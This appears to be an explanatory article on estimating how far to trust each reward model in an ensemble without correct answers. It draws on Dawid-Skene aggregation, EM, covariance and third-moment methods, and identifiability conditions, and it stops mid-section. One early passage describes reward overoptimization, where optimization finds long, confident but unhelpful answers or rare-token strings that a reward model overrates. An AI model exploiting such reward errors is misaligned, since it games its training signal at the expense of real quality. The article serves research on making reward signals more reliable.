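# Estimating how far to trust each reward model in an ensemble without ground truth

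## Reward models, ensembles and the problem of checking them without answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response, usually one written by a language model, and returns a number meant to represent the response's quality. Developers need these scores because no formula measures most of what they want from a language model. A script can often compare a response in mathematics or programming with a known solution, but no such script exists for a summary, a piece of advice or a long argument. People are too slow and too expensive to grade millions of responses, so developers use a reward model instead.

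Reward models make mistakes, so developers often use several at once. They then have to decide how far to trust each one, usually without correct answers to check it against. Statisticians faced much the same problem with doctors' ratings in the 1970s and worked out how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the ratings alone.

### How a reward model learns

The usual training data are comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training method from the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of those strengths. Applied to responses, it gives the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

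$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%.

To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into a single number. They then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one the person rejected:

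$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen response three points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores the rejected response three points higher, the loss is about 3.05, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The constant can even differ between prompts, because each comparison concerns a single prompt. A score of 4 from one reward model therefore may not mean the same as a 4 from another, and neither scale has a natural threshold for a good response. This makes it harder to combine several models.

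Other reward models learn from responses labeled correct or incorrect, and output a probability of correctness. A language model can also act as a judge, following written instructions instead of being specially trained. *Rubrics as rewards*, a newer practice, splits quality into explicit criteria, has a judge assess each one and adds up the results. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, though one that depends strongly on the judge. Some judges only pick the better of two responses. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that such a judge gives neither response a score, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. Here, "verifier" means any reward model or judge, and "ensemble" means several verifiers whose scores or votes are combined into one.

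### What the scores are for

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model is not changed.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This cycle repeats, often over thousands of batches. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

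Either way, the process searches for responses that score well, and a response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Lambert's examples of overrated responses include long, confident but unhelpful answers and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. If the search goes on long enough, it reaches a point where raising the score further lowers true quality, which is called overoptimization.

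Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On these labels they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized responses against the smaller models while watching the gold score. For best-of-N selection the gold score followed a simple curve:

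$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

The distance $d$ grows slowly with N. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this curve based on runs with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run with N up to 60,000. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the smaller reward model. Because "true quality" in this experiment is another model's score, the shape of the curve is more informative than any particular number on it.

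When people select on a noisy score, the items they choose tend to be worse than their scores suggest. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent gain is real on average. Quality still rises with the score in this simple case, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, and concluded that either their reward models' noise did not fit these assumptions or something other than noise was also involved.

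### Why use several

If one reward model overrates long answers and four others do not, averaging the five scores reduces the error, and the disagreement is a sign that a score may be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a larger reward model also resists overoptimization better, but it needs a larger pretrained language model, whereas fine-tuning a few more copies of a small one takes little compute.

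Many off-the-shelf verifiers are also available, but they vary widely in quality. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick out correct answers to reasoning and mathematics questions. The success rates of individual verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points. An equal-weight average, the mean of the verifiers' normalized scores, gives the worst verifier as much weight as the best. It would be better to weight verifiers by quality, but measuring quality seems to require known correct answers, and the problem arises mainly when there are too few of these.

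### Raters with no answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated the error rates of medical raters without knowing the correct answers. Five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's fitness before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the patients three times, several weeks apart. Dawid and Skene treated each patient's true category as a latent truth, an unobserved quantity behind the ratings, and gave each anaesthetist a separate table of error rates. They then estimated the true categories and the error rates together from the pattern of agreement between ratings.

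Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) reanalysed the same ratings with a Bayesian version of the model in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. They estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that their mistakes were typically off by one category. The first, for example, had an estimated 86% chance of recognizing a patient in category 1. The estimates left almost no doubt about the category of 40 of the 45 patients. One of the others had a 62% probability of being in category 2 and 38% of being in category 1. These results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, because the data contain no correct answers to check them against.

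The method had a much bigger use once researchers began to buy labels over the internet. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, the image collection behind many advances in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Li, Yu and Zhou (2013) describe workers who earn perhaps one cent per image whatever they answer, with no ground truth to grade them against, so some may click at random. Taking a majority vote among several workers gives careful workers and random clickers equal weight. Annotator aggregation methods were developed to improve on this by inferring the true labels and each annotator's reliability from the labels alone.

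### Putting reward models in the workers' place

The mathematics applies directly to reward models because it does not require annotators to be people. Ibrahim and colleagues count trained algorithms among the possible annotators.

| In crowdsourcing | In an ensemble of reward models |
|---|---|
| Worker | Reward model or language-model judge |
| Item | One response, or a pair of responses to the same prompt |
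| Label | A score above or below a threshold, or a preference within the pair |
| Unknown true label | Whether the response is correct, or which of the two is better |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues made this translation in a system called Weaver. Every verifier scores every response, and Weaver converts each score into a yes or no vote, then uses a statistical model to estimate each verifier's accuracy from the votes. It still uses correct labels for 1% of the data, often only five or ten questions, to estimate, among other things, the share of responses that are correct. Pairwise comparisons need no threshold, because a reward model votes for whichever response it scores higher, and any constant added to its scores cancels out.

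The analogy with crowd workers is imperfect in several ways. An ensemble commonly has five verifiers, and 33 is a large number, whereas ImageNet had 25,000 workers. There is still plenty of evidence about each reward model, because it can score the whole collection, while a worker labels only a small part. But in a large crowd, the other workers' labels usually outweigh one worker's odd mistake, and in a group of five they may not.

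Reward models are also deterministic. The anaesthetist who rated everyone three times could disagree with an earlier rating, and such disagreement exposes carelessness. An ordinary reward model will give the same response the same score every time, so asking again teaches nothing. When it is wrong about a response it is wrong for good, and its errors are random only in the sense that they vary from one response to the next. (A judge that samples its verdicts can waver, although Lambert notes that users often switch the sampling off.)

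The most serious problem with applying annotator aggregation to reward models is their shared training. Classic aggregation assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one annotator's error doesn't help predict another's. That is a tolerable simplification for anaesthetists trained at different hospitals, but it looks doubtful for the five reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments they also deliberately flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement, so all five models learned from the same wrong labels.

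What counts as the latent truth also depends on the task. A mathematical answer is right or wrong regardless of opinion, but for open-ended writing the truth is presumably what people would prefer, and people differ. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%.

### Three meanings of reliability

A reward model's reliability can mean three different numbers. The simplest is overall accuracy, the share of responses on which the verifier's vote matches the truth. It is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. For example, a verifier that approves 90% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones is 80% accurate when 80% of the responses are right, which is no better than a verifier that approves everything. On hard questions, where perhaps 20% of responses are right, its accuracy drops to 50%.

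Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The verifier here has a 90% chance of approving a right response and a 40% chance of rejecting a wrong one (in medicine, these rates are called sensitivity and specificity). If it behaves the same way on both sets of questions, these rates stay the same while its accuracy changes. They also show what kind of mistake to expect, which matters because, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues observe, reward models and judges tend to approve too many wrong responses.

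A user can't tell from either figure whether to trust the verifier on a particular response. A reward model may be excellent on algebra and close to guessing on contract law, and a single pair of hit rates averages over the two. Best-of-N selection needs accuracy on a given input, or per-input reliability, because it always chooses among responses to one prompt. This is also the hardest kind of reliability to estimate from agreement alone. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) criticises Dawid and Skene's model for a related omission: it adjusts for each rater's sensitivity and specificity but not for some items being harder than others. A method would need to capture both this difficulty, which affects every rater, and weaknesses that may be specific to one reward model, such as poor accuracy on contract law.

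There are roughly four views on estimating these numbers without answers. Optimists think the pattern of agreement among verifiers is enough to show how reliable each one is. Critics reply that a shared error, a mistake that most or all of the verifiers make on the same response, looks just like agreement on the truth. Others doubt that the estimates are worth the trouble, because an equal-weight average, or a cautious rule such as taking the lowest score, already does well enough. Still others would rather spend the effort on an anchor, a source of truth from outside the ensemble, such as a few human labels.

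## The view that agreement reveals reliability

Two verifiers that are both usually right must usually agree, because a yes-or-no question has only one right answer. A verifier that guesses at random agrees with any other verifier half the time, however accurate the other one is. Agreement rates therefore carry information about accuracy. Optimists hold that, with three or more verifiers and plenty of responses, a user can work out from these rates how accurate each verifier is without seeing any correct answers. This is a theorem under certain assumptions, and the proof for three verifiers takes a few lines.

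### The Dawid-Skene model

The usual assumptions come from Dawid and Skene's work on the anaesthetists. Their model of how a table of ratings might have come about has three parts.

The label prior $d(k)$ is the share of items whose true category is $k$. For responses that are either right or wrong, this is a single number, the share that are right.

Each annotator $m$ also has a confusion matrix $A_m$, whose entry $A_m(k',k)$ is the probability that the annotator labels an item $k'$ when its true category is $k$. With two categories, the matrix has only two free entries, the annotator's accuracy on right responses (sensitivity) and on wrong responses (specificity).

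The last ingredient is conditional independence, which allows the annotators' probabilities to be multiplied together. The probability of seeing the labels $k_1,\dots,k_M$ from $M$ annotators is then

$$P(k_1,\dots,k_M)=\sum_k d(k)\prod_{m=1}^{M}A_m(k_m,k)$$

Suppose three verifiers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, each equally accurate on right and wrong responses, and half the responses are right. All three approve a right response with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. The average of the two is 0.22, so the model predicts unanimous approval for 22% of responses. It predicts the frequencies of the other seven vote patterns in the same way. Estimation works backwards from the observed frequencies of the patterns to the verifiers' accuracies.

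Agreement might reveal reliability when the votes supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three verifiers have seven unknowns, namely two hit rates each and the share of right responses. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. Two verifiers have five unknowns but supply only three numbers, while five verifiers have 11 unknowns and supply 31.

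Finer grading scales require more parameters for each judge. In *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, Li and Yu (2014) note that the full confusion matrix has $L(L-1)$ free entries for $L$ categories and often overfits small data sets. A judge that grades from one to five would need 20 parameters. The simplest alternative is the "one-coin" model, which gives each annotator a single accuracy whatever the true category.

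### The algorithm

The user could estimate each verifier's hit rates by counting if they knew which responses were right, and could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each response is right if they knew the hit rates. They know neither, so Dawid and Skene alternated between the two calculations. This is an example of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. For yes-or-no votes, it works as follows.

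1. Give each response $n$ a starting probability $q_n$ of being right. The share of verifiers that approve it is a common choice.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and count (the M-step). A response with $q_n = 0.7$ counts as 0.7 of a right response and 0.3 of a wrong one. Verifier $m$'s sensitivity $\psi_m$ and specificity $\eta_m$ become

$$\psi_m=\frac{\sum_{n:\,m\text{ approves}} q_n}{\sum_n q_n},\qquad \eta_m=\frac{\sum_{n:\,m\text{ rejects}}(1-q_n)}{\sum_n (1-q_n)}$$

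 and the estimated share of right responses, $d$, becomes the average of the $q_n$.

3. Recompute each $q_n$ from the new hit rates by Bayes' rule (the E-step). Here $R_n$ is the probability of the votes on response $n$ if it is right, and $W_n$ the probability of the same votes if it is wrong. Each is a product of one factor per verifier.

$$q_n=\frac{d\,R_n}{d\,R_n+(1-d)\,W_n}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

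With unlimited data, the three verifiers above all agree on 44% of responses. The third dissents alone on 30%, the second on 14% and the first on 12%. If the algorithm starts by taking the majority verdict as the truth, and assumes balanced classes and one accuracy per verifier, its first count gives accuracies of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. This overestimates the weakest verifier's accuracy, because its own vote helps decide the majority. After one round of Bayes' rule and recounting, the estimates are 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63. Later rounds slowly approach the true values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

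No round of EM makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but EM can still stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the hit rates improves the fit but a quite different set would. Gao and Zhou (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe one way this can happen. If an annotator's estimated accuracy reaches exactly 1, the algorithm takes that annotator's labels as the truth, so the next round estimates its accuracy as 1 again. To prevent this, they keep every estimate a small distance away from 0 and 1.

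A better starting point also helps EM. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, divide the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each. They estimate the groups' confusion matrices directly from the statistics of these averages, use them to estimate each annotator's matrix, and then run EM. They prove that if the three groups are informative enough, even a single round of EM from this start achieves the best possible error rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Dawid and Skene's method had long been criticized for lacking a guarantee, though it worked in practice.

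### Recovering accuracy from three agreement rates

A direct calculation shows why the answer can be recovered at all, which EM does not make obvious. Code approval as +1 and rejection as −1, and code the truth $y$ in the same way. Assume that right and wrong responses are equally common and that each verifier is equally accurate on both. Comparisons between two responses meet these conditions by construction if the user shuffles which response comes first and the reward model scores each one separately.

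Write verifier $i$'s vote as $v_i = y\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is +1 if the verifier is correct and −1 if it is mistaken. If its accuracy is $p_i$, the average of $e_i$ is

$$a_i = p_i-(1-p_i)=2p_i-1$$

Call $a_i$ the verifier's edge. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip and negative for a verifier that does worse than chance. Now multiply the votes of two verifiers:

$$v_1v_2=y^2e_1e_2=e_1e_2$$

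The truth has dropped out, because $y^2$ is 1 whether the response is right or wrong. If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$E[v_1v_2]=a_1a_2$$

The left side needs no correct answers. It is the rate at which the two verifiers agree minus the rate at which they disagree. A third verifier gives two more equations of the same form, and dividing eliminates the other two edges:

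$$a_1^2=\frac{E[v_1v_2]\;E[v_1v_3]}{E[v_2v_3]}$$

Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. A user who doesn't know these values would observe the following.

| Pair of verifiers | How often they agree | Average product of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 2 and 3 | 56% | 0.12 |

The formula gives $a_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$, so $a_1 = 0.8$ and the first verifier's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation correctly gives edges of 0.6 and 0.2 for the other two. Informally, the first verifier gets the highest estimate because it agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other.

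With more than three verifiers, each has several pairs of others that could serve as its reference. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, use the pair with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, to avoid dividing by a small, noisy number, which would magnify the noise. Their algorithm keeps only running totals for each pair, so a user could update the estimates as new responses arrive without going back over the earlier data.

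### From accuracies to weights

Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule also says how to combine the votes. With balanced classes, the log-odds that a response is right are the sum of the votes, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid v)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid v)}=\sum_i w_iv_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Bonald and Combes prove that approving a response when this sum is positive makes the fewest errors of any rule, a result that goes back to voting theory in the 1980s. The weights for accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The best verifier outvotes the other two together, because their weights add up to only about 1.79. A simple majority vote among the three is right 87.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the best verifier alone.

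The best verifier should not always overrule the others. If another 0.8 verifier replaces the 0.6 one, the two weaker verifiers have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to overrule the first. The best rule is then an ordinary majority vote, which is right 92.8% of the time, more often than any single verifier. Whether to follow the best verifier or the majority depends on the verifiers' accuracies, which is why the optimists think those accuracies are worth estimating.

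The sum also indicates how sure to be. In the original trio, when the first verifier disagrees with the other two, the response it favours has only a 60% chance of being correct. When all three agree, the chance is about 98%. A verifier with an accuracy of 0.3 gets a weight of −0.85, so its approvals count as evidence against a response.

If a verifier's two hit rates differ, its approvals and rejections have different weights. An approval adds $\log\big(\psi/(1-\eta)\big)$ to the log-odds that a response is right, and a rejection adds $\log\big((1-\psi)/\eta\big)$. For the earlier lenient verifier, which approves 90% of right responses and 60% of wrong ones, an approval adds only 0.41, while a rejection subtracts 1.39. A plain vote gives the two equal and opposite weights, which loses most of the information this verifier can contribute. This matters for reward models because they tend to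 approve too much. If right and wrong responses are not equally common, the user also adds the prior log-odds, which is −1.39 when only 20% of responses are right.

Crowdsourcing experiments give some evidence that the estimates are good enough to use. Ibrahim and colleagues report error rates on three sets of Mechanical Turk labels, for which researchers held back the correct answers to score each method.

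| Data set | Items | Workers | Errors, majority vote | Errors, Dawid-Skene with EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (relevance of search results) | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird (bird photographs) | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

The gain is large on the bird photographs and modest on the search results. Another method in the comparison, which assumes a single accuracy per worker and reads the labels from an eigenvector, did worse than majority voting on all three sets, with an error rate of 49% on RTE. That method needs every worker to label every item, which crowd workers rarely do but reward models can, so its failure may not carry over to reward models. The gains from the other methods may not carry over either, because five models trained on similar data have more in common than hundreds of strangers on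 the internet.

### When right and wrong responses are not equally common

The simple formula fails on hard problems, where most responses are wrong. Two verifiers that each approve 90% of responses at random agree 82% of the time, even though their votes are unrelated to correctness. The solution is to subtract each verifier's average vote before multiplying, which means working with covariances.

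Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, worked out what the covariances contain. Let $b$ be the class imbalance, the share of right responses minus the share of wrong ones. Let $\pi_i=(\psi_i+\eta_i)/2$ be verifier $i$'s balanced accuracy, the average of its two hit rates. Its average vote is $2\psi_i-1$ on right responses and $1-2\eta_i$ on wrong ones, a difference of $2(2\pi_i-1)$. If errors are independent, two verifiers' votes vary together only because both respond to the truth. The covariance of verifiers $i$ and $j$ is therefore

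$$q_{ij}=(1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)$$

This is again one number per verifier, multiplied in pairs. If the user writes all the covariances in a square table, the entries off the diagonal match those of a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose every entry is the product of a row number and a column number. Here the number for verifier $i$ is

$$u_i=\sqrt{1-b^2}\,(2\pi_i-1)$$

The diagonal contains each verifier's variance, which does not fit the pattern, so Parisi and colleagues replace the diagonal entries with values computed from the other entries. They then take the leading eigenvector, the standard way to find the single list of numbers that best reproduces such a matrix. Its entries are proportional to the $u_i$, which is enough to rank the verifiers without knowing $b$, because the factor $\sqrt{1-b^2}$ is the same for all of them.

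To test the ranking, Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8. The most accurate classifier ranked first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. They point out that ranking the classifiers using the correct labels for all 600 items would also sometimes put the wrong one first. They also tried 33 machine-learning algorithms on 17 real data sets, each trained on a different subset of the data. Where the errors were close to independent, the covariance table was nearly rank-one, with more than 80% of its variance along a single direction. Where many of the algorithms were barely better than chance, starting EM from the eigenvector avoided poor solutions that EM sometimes reached from a majority vote.

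Parisi and colleagues also used the eigenvector entries as voting weights. These entries are proportional to each verifier's edge, which approximates the log-odds well only when every verifier is close to chance. For the earlier trio, the weights would be in the proportions 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the best verifier would tie with the other two when it should outvote them.

To fix this, a user needs the actual hit rates, and those depend on $b$. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to get them. A verifier's average vote is $\mu_i=\psi_i-\eta_i+b(2\pi_i-1)$, and combining this with $u_i$ gives

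$$\psi_i=\frac12\left(1+\mu_i+u_i\sqrt{\frac{1-b}{1+b}}\right),\qquad \eta_i=\frac12\left(1-\mu_i+u_i\sqrt{\frac{1+b}{1-b}}\right)$$

The two square roots are reciprocals of each other. (A preprint by Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), *FUSE*, which applies the method to language-model verifiers, misprints the second as a copy of the first.)

Sometimes $b$ is known in advance, as when epidemiologists know how common a disease is, or when a user labels a small sample of responses to find out, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues do. Otherwise it has to come from the votes. Averages and covariances cannot supply it, but the votes of three verifiers taken together can. Subtract each verifier's average, multiply the three results and take the mean. Jaffe and colleagues prove that if the three err independently, this third moment is

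$$T_{ijk}=\frac{-2b}{\sqrt{1-b^2}}\;u_i\,u_j\,u_k$$

It measures lopsidedness. When right and wrong responses are equally common it is zero, and when right responses are rare, all three verifiers occasionally swing far above their averages at the same time. Dividing by the three $u$ values cancels the accuracies and leaves a number that depends only on the imbalance:

$$\alpha=\frac{T_{ijk}}{u_iu_ju_k}=\frac{-2b}{\sqrt{1-b^2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{-\alpha}{\sqrt{4+\alpha^2}}$$

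An example shows all the steps. Suppose 20% of responses are right, so $b=-0.6$. Verifier A is the lenient one, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.4. Verifier B has 0.8 and 0.9, and verifier C has 0.7 and 0.8. With unlimited data, the user would observe:

- average votes of 0.32, −0.52 and −0.40 for A, B and C;
- covariances of 0.1344 for A and B, 0.096 for A and C, and 0.224 for B and C;
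- a third moment of 0.08064.

The three-verifier formula applies to covariances just as it did to products, so $u_A^2=0.1344\times0.096/0.224=0.0576$ and $u_A=0.24$. Similarly, $u_B=0.56$ and $u_C=0.40$. Their product is 0.05376, so $\alpha=0.08064/0.05376=1.5$ and $b=-1.5/2.5=-0.6$, its true value. The two square roots are then 2 and 0.5. Verifier A's sensitivity is $(1+0.32+0.48)/2=0.9$ and its specificity is $(1-0.32+0.12)/2=0.4$, both of which are correct. The misprinted formula would give a specificity of 0.58, making the verifier look much stricter than it is.

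Jaffe and colleagues also find $b$ a second way, by trying each possible value, computing the hit rates it would imply, and keeping the value that makes the full set of votes most probable. In their simulations this was more accurate than using the third moment, although it assumes that all the verifiers err independently, not just every three of them. They also used ten classifiers, each trained on 200 examples, to separate gamma rays from background noise in a real data set of 19,000 telescope events. Weights from the estimated hit rates beat the eigenvector weights in all 30 repetitions, by about two percentage points on average, and both beat majority voting by a wide margin.

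### What identification requires

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine it uniquely. For yes-or-no votes, every verifier's hit rates are identifiable if at least three verifiers do better or worse than chance, most verifiers beat chance, and the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent. There must also be both right and wrong responses, since nobody can measure how a verifier treats a kind of response that never occurs.

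Three verifiers are necessary because two give only one average product, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies. An average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 as well as it fits 0.98 and 0.75, and more data can't determine which pair is correct. A third verifier that guesses doesn't help, because its average product with each of the others is zero and the formula for the first verifier's edge becomes zero divided by zero. Bonald and Combes prove that adding any number of guessers still leaves the accuracies of the two informative verifiers undetermined.

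Conditional independence lets the average of a product split into a product of averages. Without it, agreement between two verifiers could come from the truth or from a common mistake, but the formulas count all of it as coming from the truth. If the third verifier in the first example were a copy of the second, the calculation would give both copies an accuracy of 100% and the best verifier 74%. The covariances require independence within every pair of verifiers, the third moment within every three, and EM and the weighted vote across the whole ensemble at once.

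The last condition determines the sign of $a_1$, since the formula gives only $a_1^2$. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped on every response and the sign of every verifier's edge were reversed, the votes would look the same. Votes alone therefore can't show whether an ensemble is mostly right or mostly wrong, and the user needs some outside belief to decide.

Researchers have used several versions of this belief that are not equivalent. Parisi and colleagues and Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. Bonald and Combes assume that the edges add up to more than zero, and Gao and Zhou make the equivalent assumption that the average accuracy exceeds one half. An ensemble with edges of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.1 satisfies the second assumption but violates the first. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a weaker requirement for the one-coin model, where it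 is also enough to know that one particular annotator is better than chance. This seems the easiest condition for reward models to meet, because developers rarely deploy a model that has not beaten chance on some benchmark. The condition could still fail on a collection of deliberately misleading responses.

With more than two categories, the sign problem becomes the problem of matching labels to groups of items. With five grades, for example, we can infer from the data that the items fall into five groups and how each annotator treats each group, but not which grade each group deserves. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by dividing the annotators into three sets and assuming that, on average within each set, annotators give the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. They also require each set's confusion matrix to be invertible, which rules out a set that treats two categories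 identically.

### What pairs of annotators can do alone

Third moments are harder to estimate than covariances, particularly when few annotators label the same items. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) uses only counts of how often each pair of annotators gives each combination of labels. It shows that these counts determine every annotator's confusion matrix if, for each category, some annotator almost never gives that category's label to items from other categories.

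For yes-or-no votes, specialists help by narrowing the possible values of the class imbalance $b$, the only quantity that averages and covariances leave undetermined. Suppose one verifier never approves a wrong response, so its specificity is exactly 1. In Jaffe and colleagues' formula, any guess at $b$ above the true value would put this specificity above 1, which is impossible. If another verifier never rejects a right response, any guess below the true value would put its sensitivity above 1. Together, the two verifiers leave only one possible value for $b$, so the third moment is unnecessary.

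An ensemble of reward models may not contain both specialists. Lenient verifiers seem easy to find. A verifier that almost never approves a wrong response would be much more valuable, but is probably rarer because verifiers generally tend to approve too much. In their 2019 paper, Ibrahim and colleagues also give a slower algorithm that can work without highly reliable annotators, and they show that under a simple random model, a larger pool is more likely to contain annotators close enough to specialists.

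Comparing annotators in pairs also takes less data than comparing them in threes. With three annotators, the number of jointly labelled items needed to estimate the frequency of each combination of labels within a given margin grows with the number of categories, but with two it does not. No annotator has to label every item, provided that each shares enough items with suitable others. These advantages matter a great deal for crowds but less for reward models, which can score every response and usually vote between two options. They could still help with judges that grade on a long scale or cost too much to run on every response.

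### How much data it takes

Agreement rates computed from $n$ responses are estimates, and their errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimated imbalance and hit rates shrink in the same proportion, so halving them takes four times as many responses. No method could make the errors shrink faster, since even a user with all the correct answers would have an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ when estimating the share of right responses.

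Estimates with the same rate can have very different amounts of error. In the first example, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, a standard approximation puts the standard error of the best verifier's estimated accuracy at about 0.05 for 1,000 responses. With 1,000 correct labels it would be about 0.01, so each labelled response gives as much precision as roughly 26 unlabelled ones. Most of the extra error comes from the weak third verifier, whose products with the others are small and therefore noisy in relative terms. If its accuracy were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the standard error would fall to about 0.017, and a labelled response would give only as much precision as about three unlabelled ones.

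Bonald and Combes derive the general rule. To estimate every verifier's edge within a margin $\epsilon$, the number of items must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,g^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a given annotator labels a given item. For each member of the ensemble, the two best reference verifiers available for judging it have edges with some geometric mean, and $g$ is the smallest of these means. If the reference verifiers' edges are half as large, the user needs 16 times as many items. Bonald and Combes prove that their algorithm needs no more items than the formula gives, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, and that no algorithm can work with substantially fewer. Determining the sign takes extra data when good and bad verifiers nearly cancel out.

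The factor $c^2$ strongly favours reward models. In a crowd where each worker labels 1% of the items, two workers overlap on only one item in 10,000. Reward models can score everything, so $c$ is 1 and every response counts for every pair. Unlabelled responses are also cheap, because a language model can generate as many as the user can afford to score. At 100,000 responses, the standard error in the difficult example falls to about 0.005, and for most purposes sampling error stops being a concern. (This assumes independent responses. Sixteen attempts at the same prompt may be worth fewer than one attempt at each of sixteen prompts.)

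The crowdsourcing theory is less encouraging about the inferred labels. Gao and Zhou prove that, in a large crowd, the share of wrong labels falls exponentially as the number of annotators grows. They also construct a crowd made up mostly of random guessers, in which majority voting keeps making mistakes however many people join, while the Dawid-Skene estimates become nearly perfect. Their upper bound on the share of wrong labels is under 2% for 100 annotators who are each 60% accurate, but 82% for five such annotators, which is too high to be useful. With an ensemble of five reward models, a large collection of responses can give very precise estimates of each model's accuracy, but many of the individual labels may still be uncertain because each response gets only five votes.

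## Reliability from preferences and raw scores

The formulas so far take yes-or-no votes on single responses. Reward models give numbers instead, and developers mostly use them to compare responses. Randomly ordering the two responses in each comparison guarantees the balanced classes and equal hit rates that the simple three-verifier formula assumes.

### Pairs seen once

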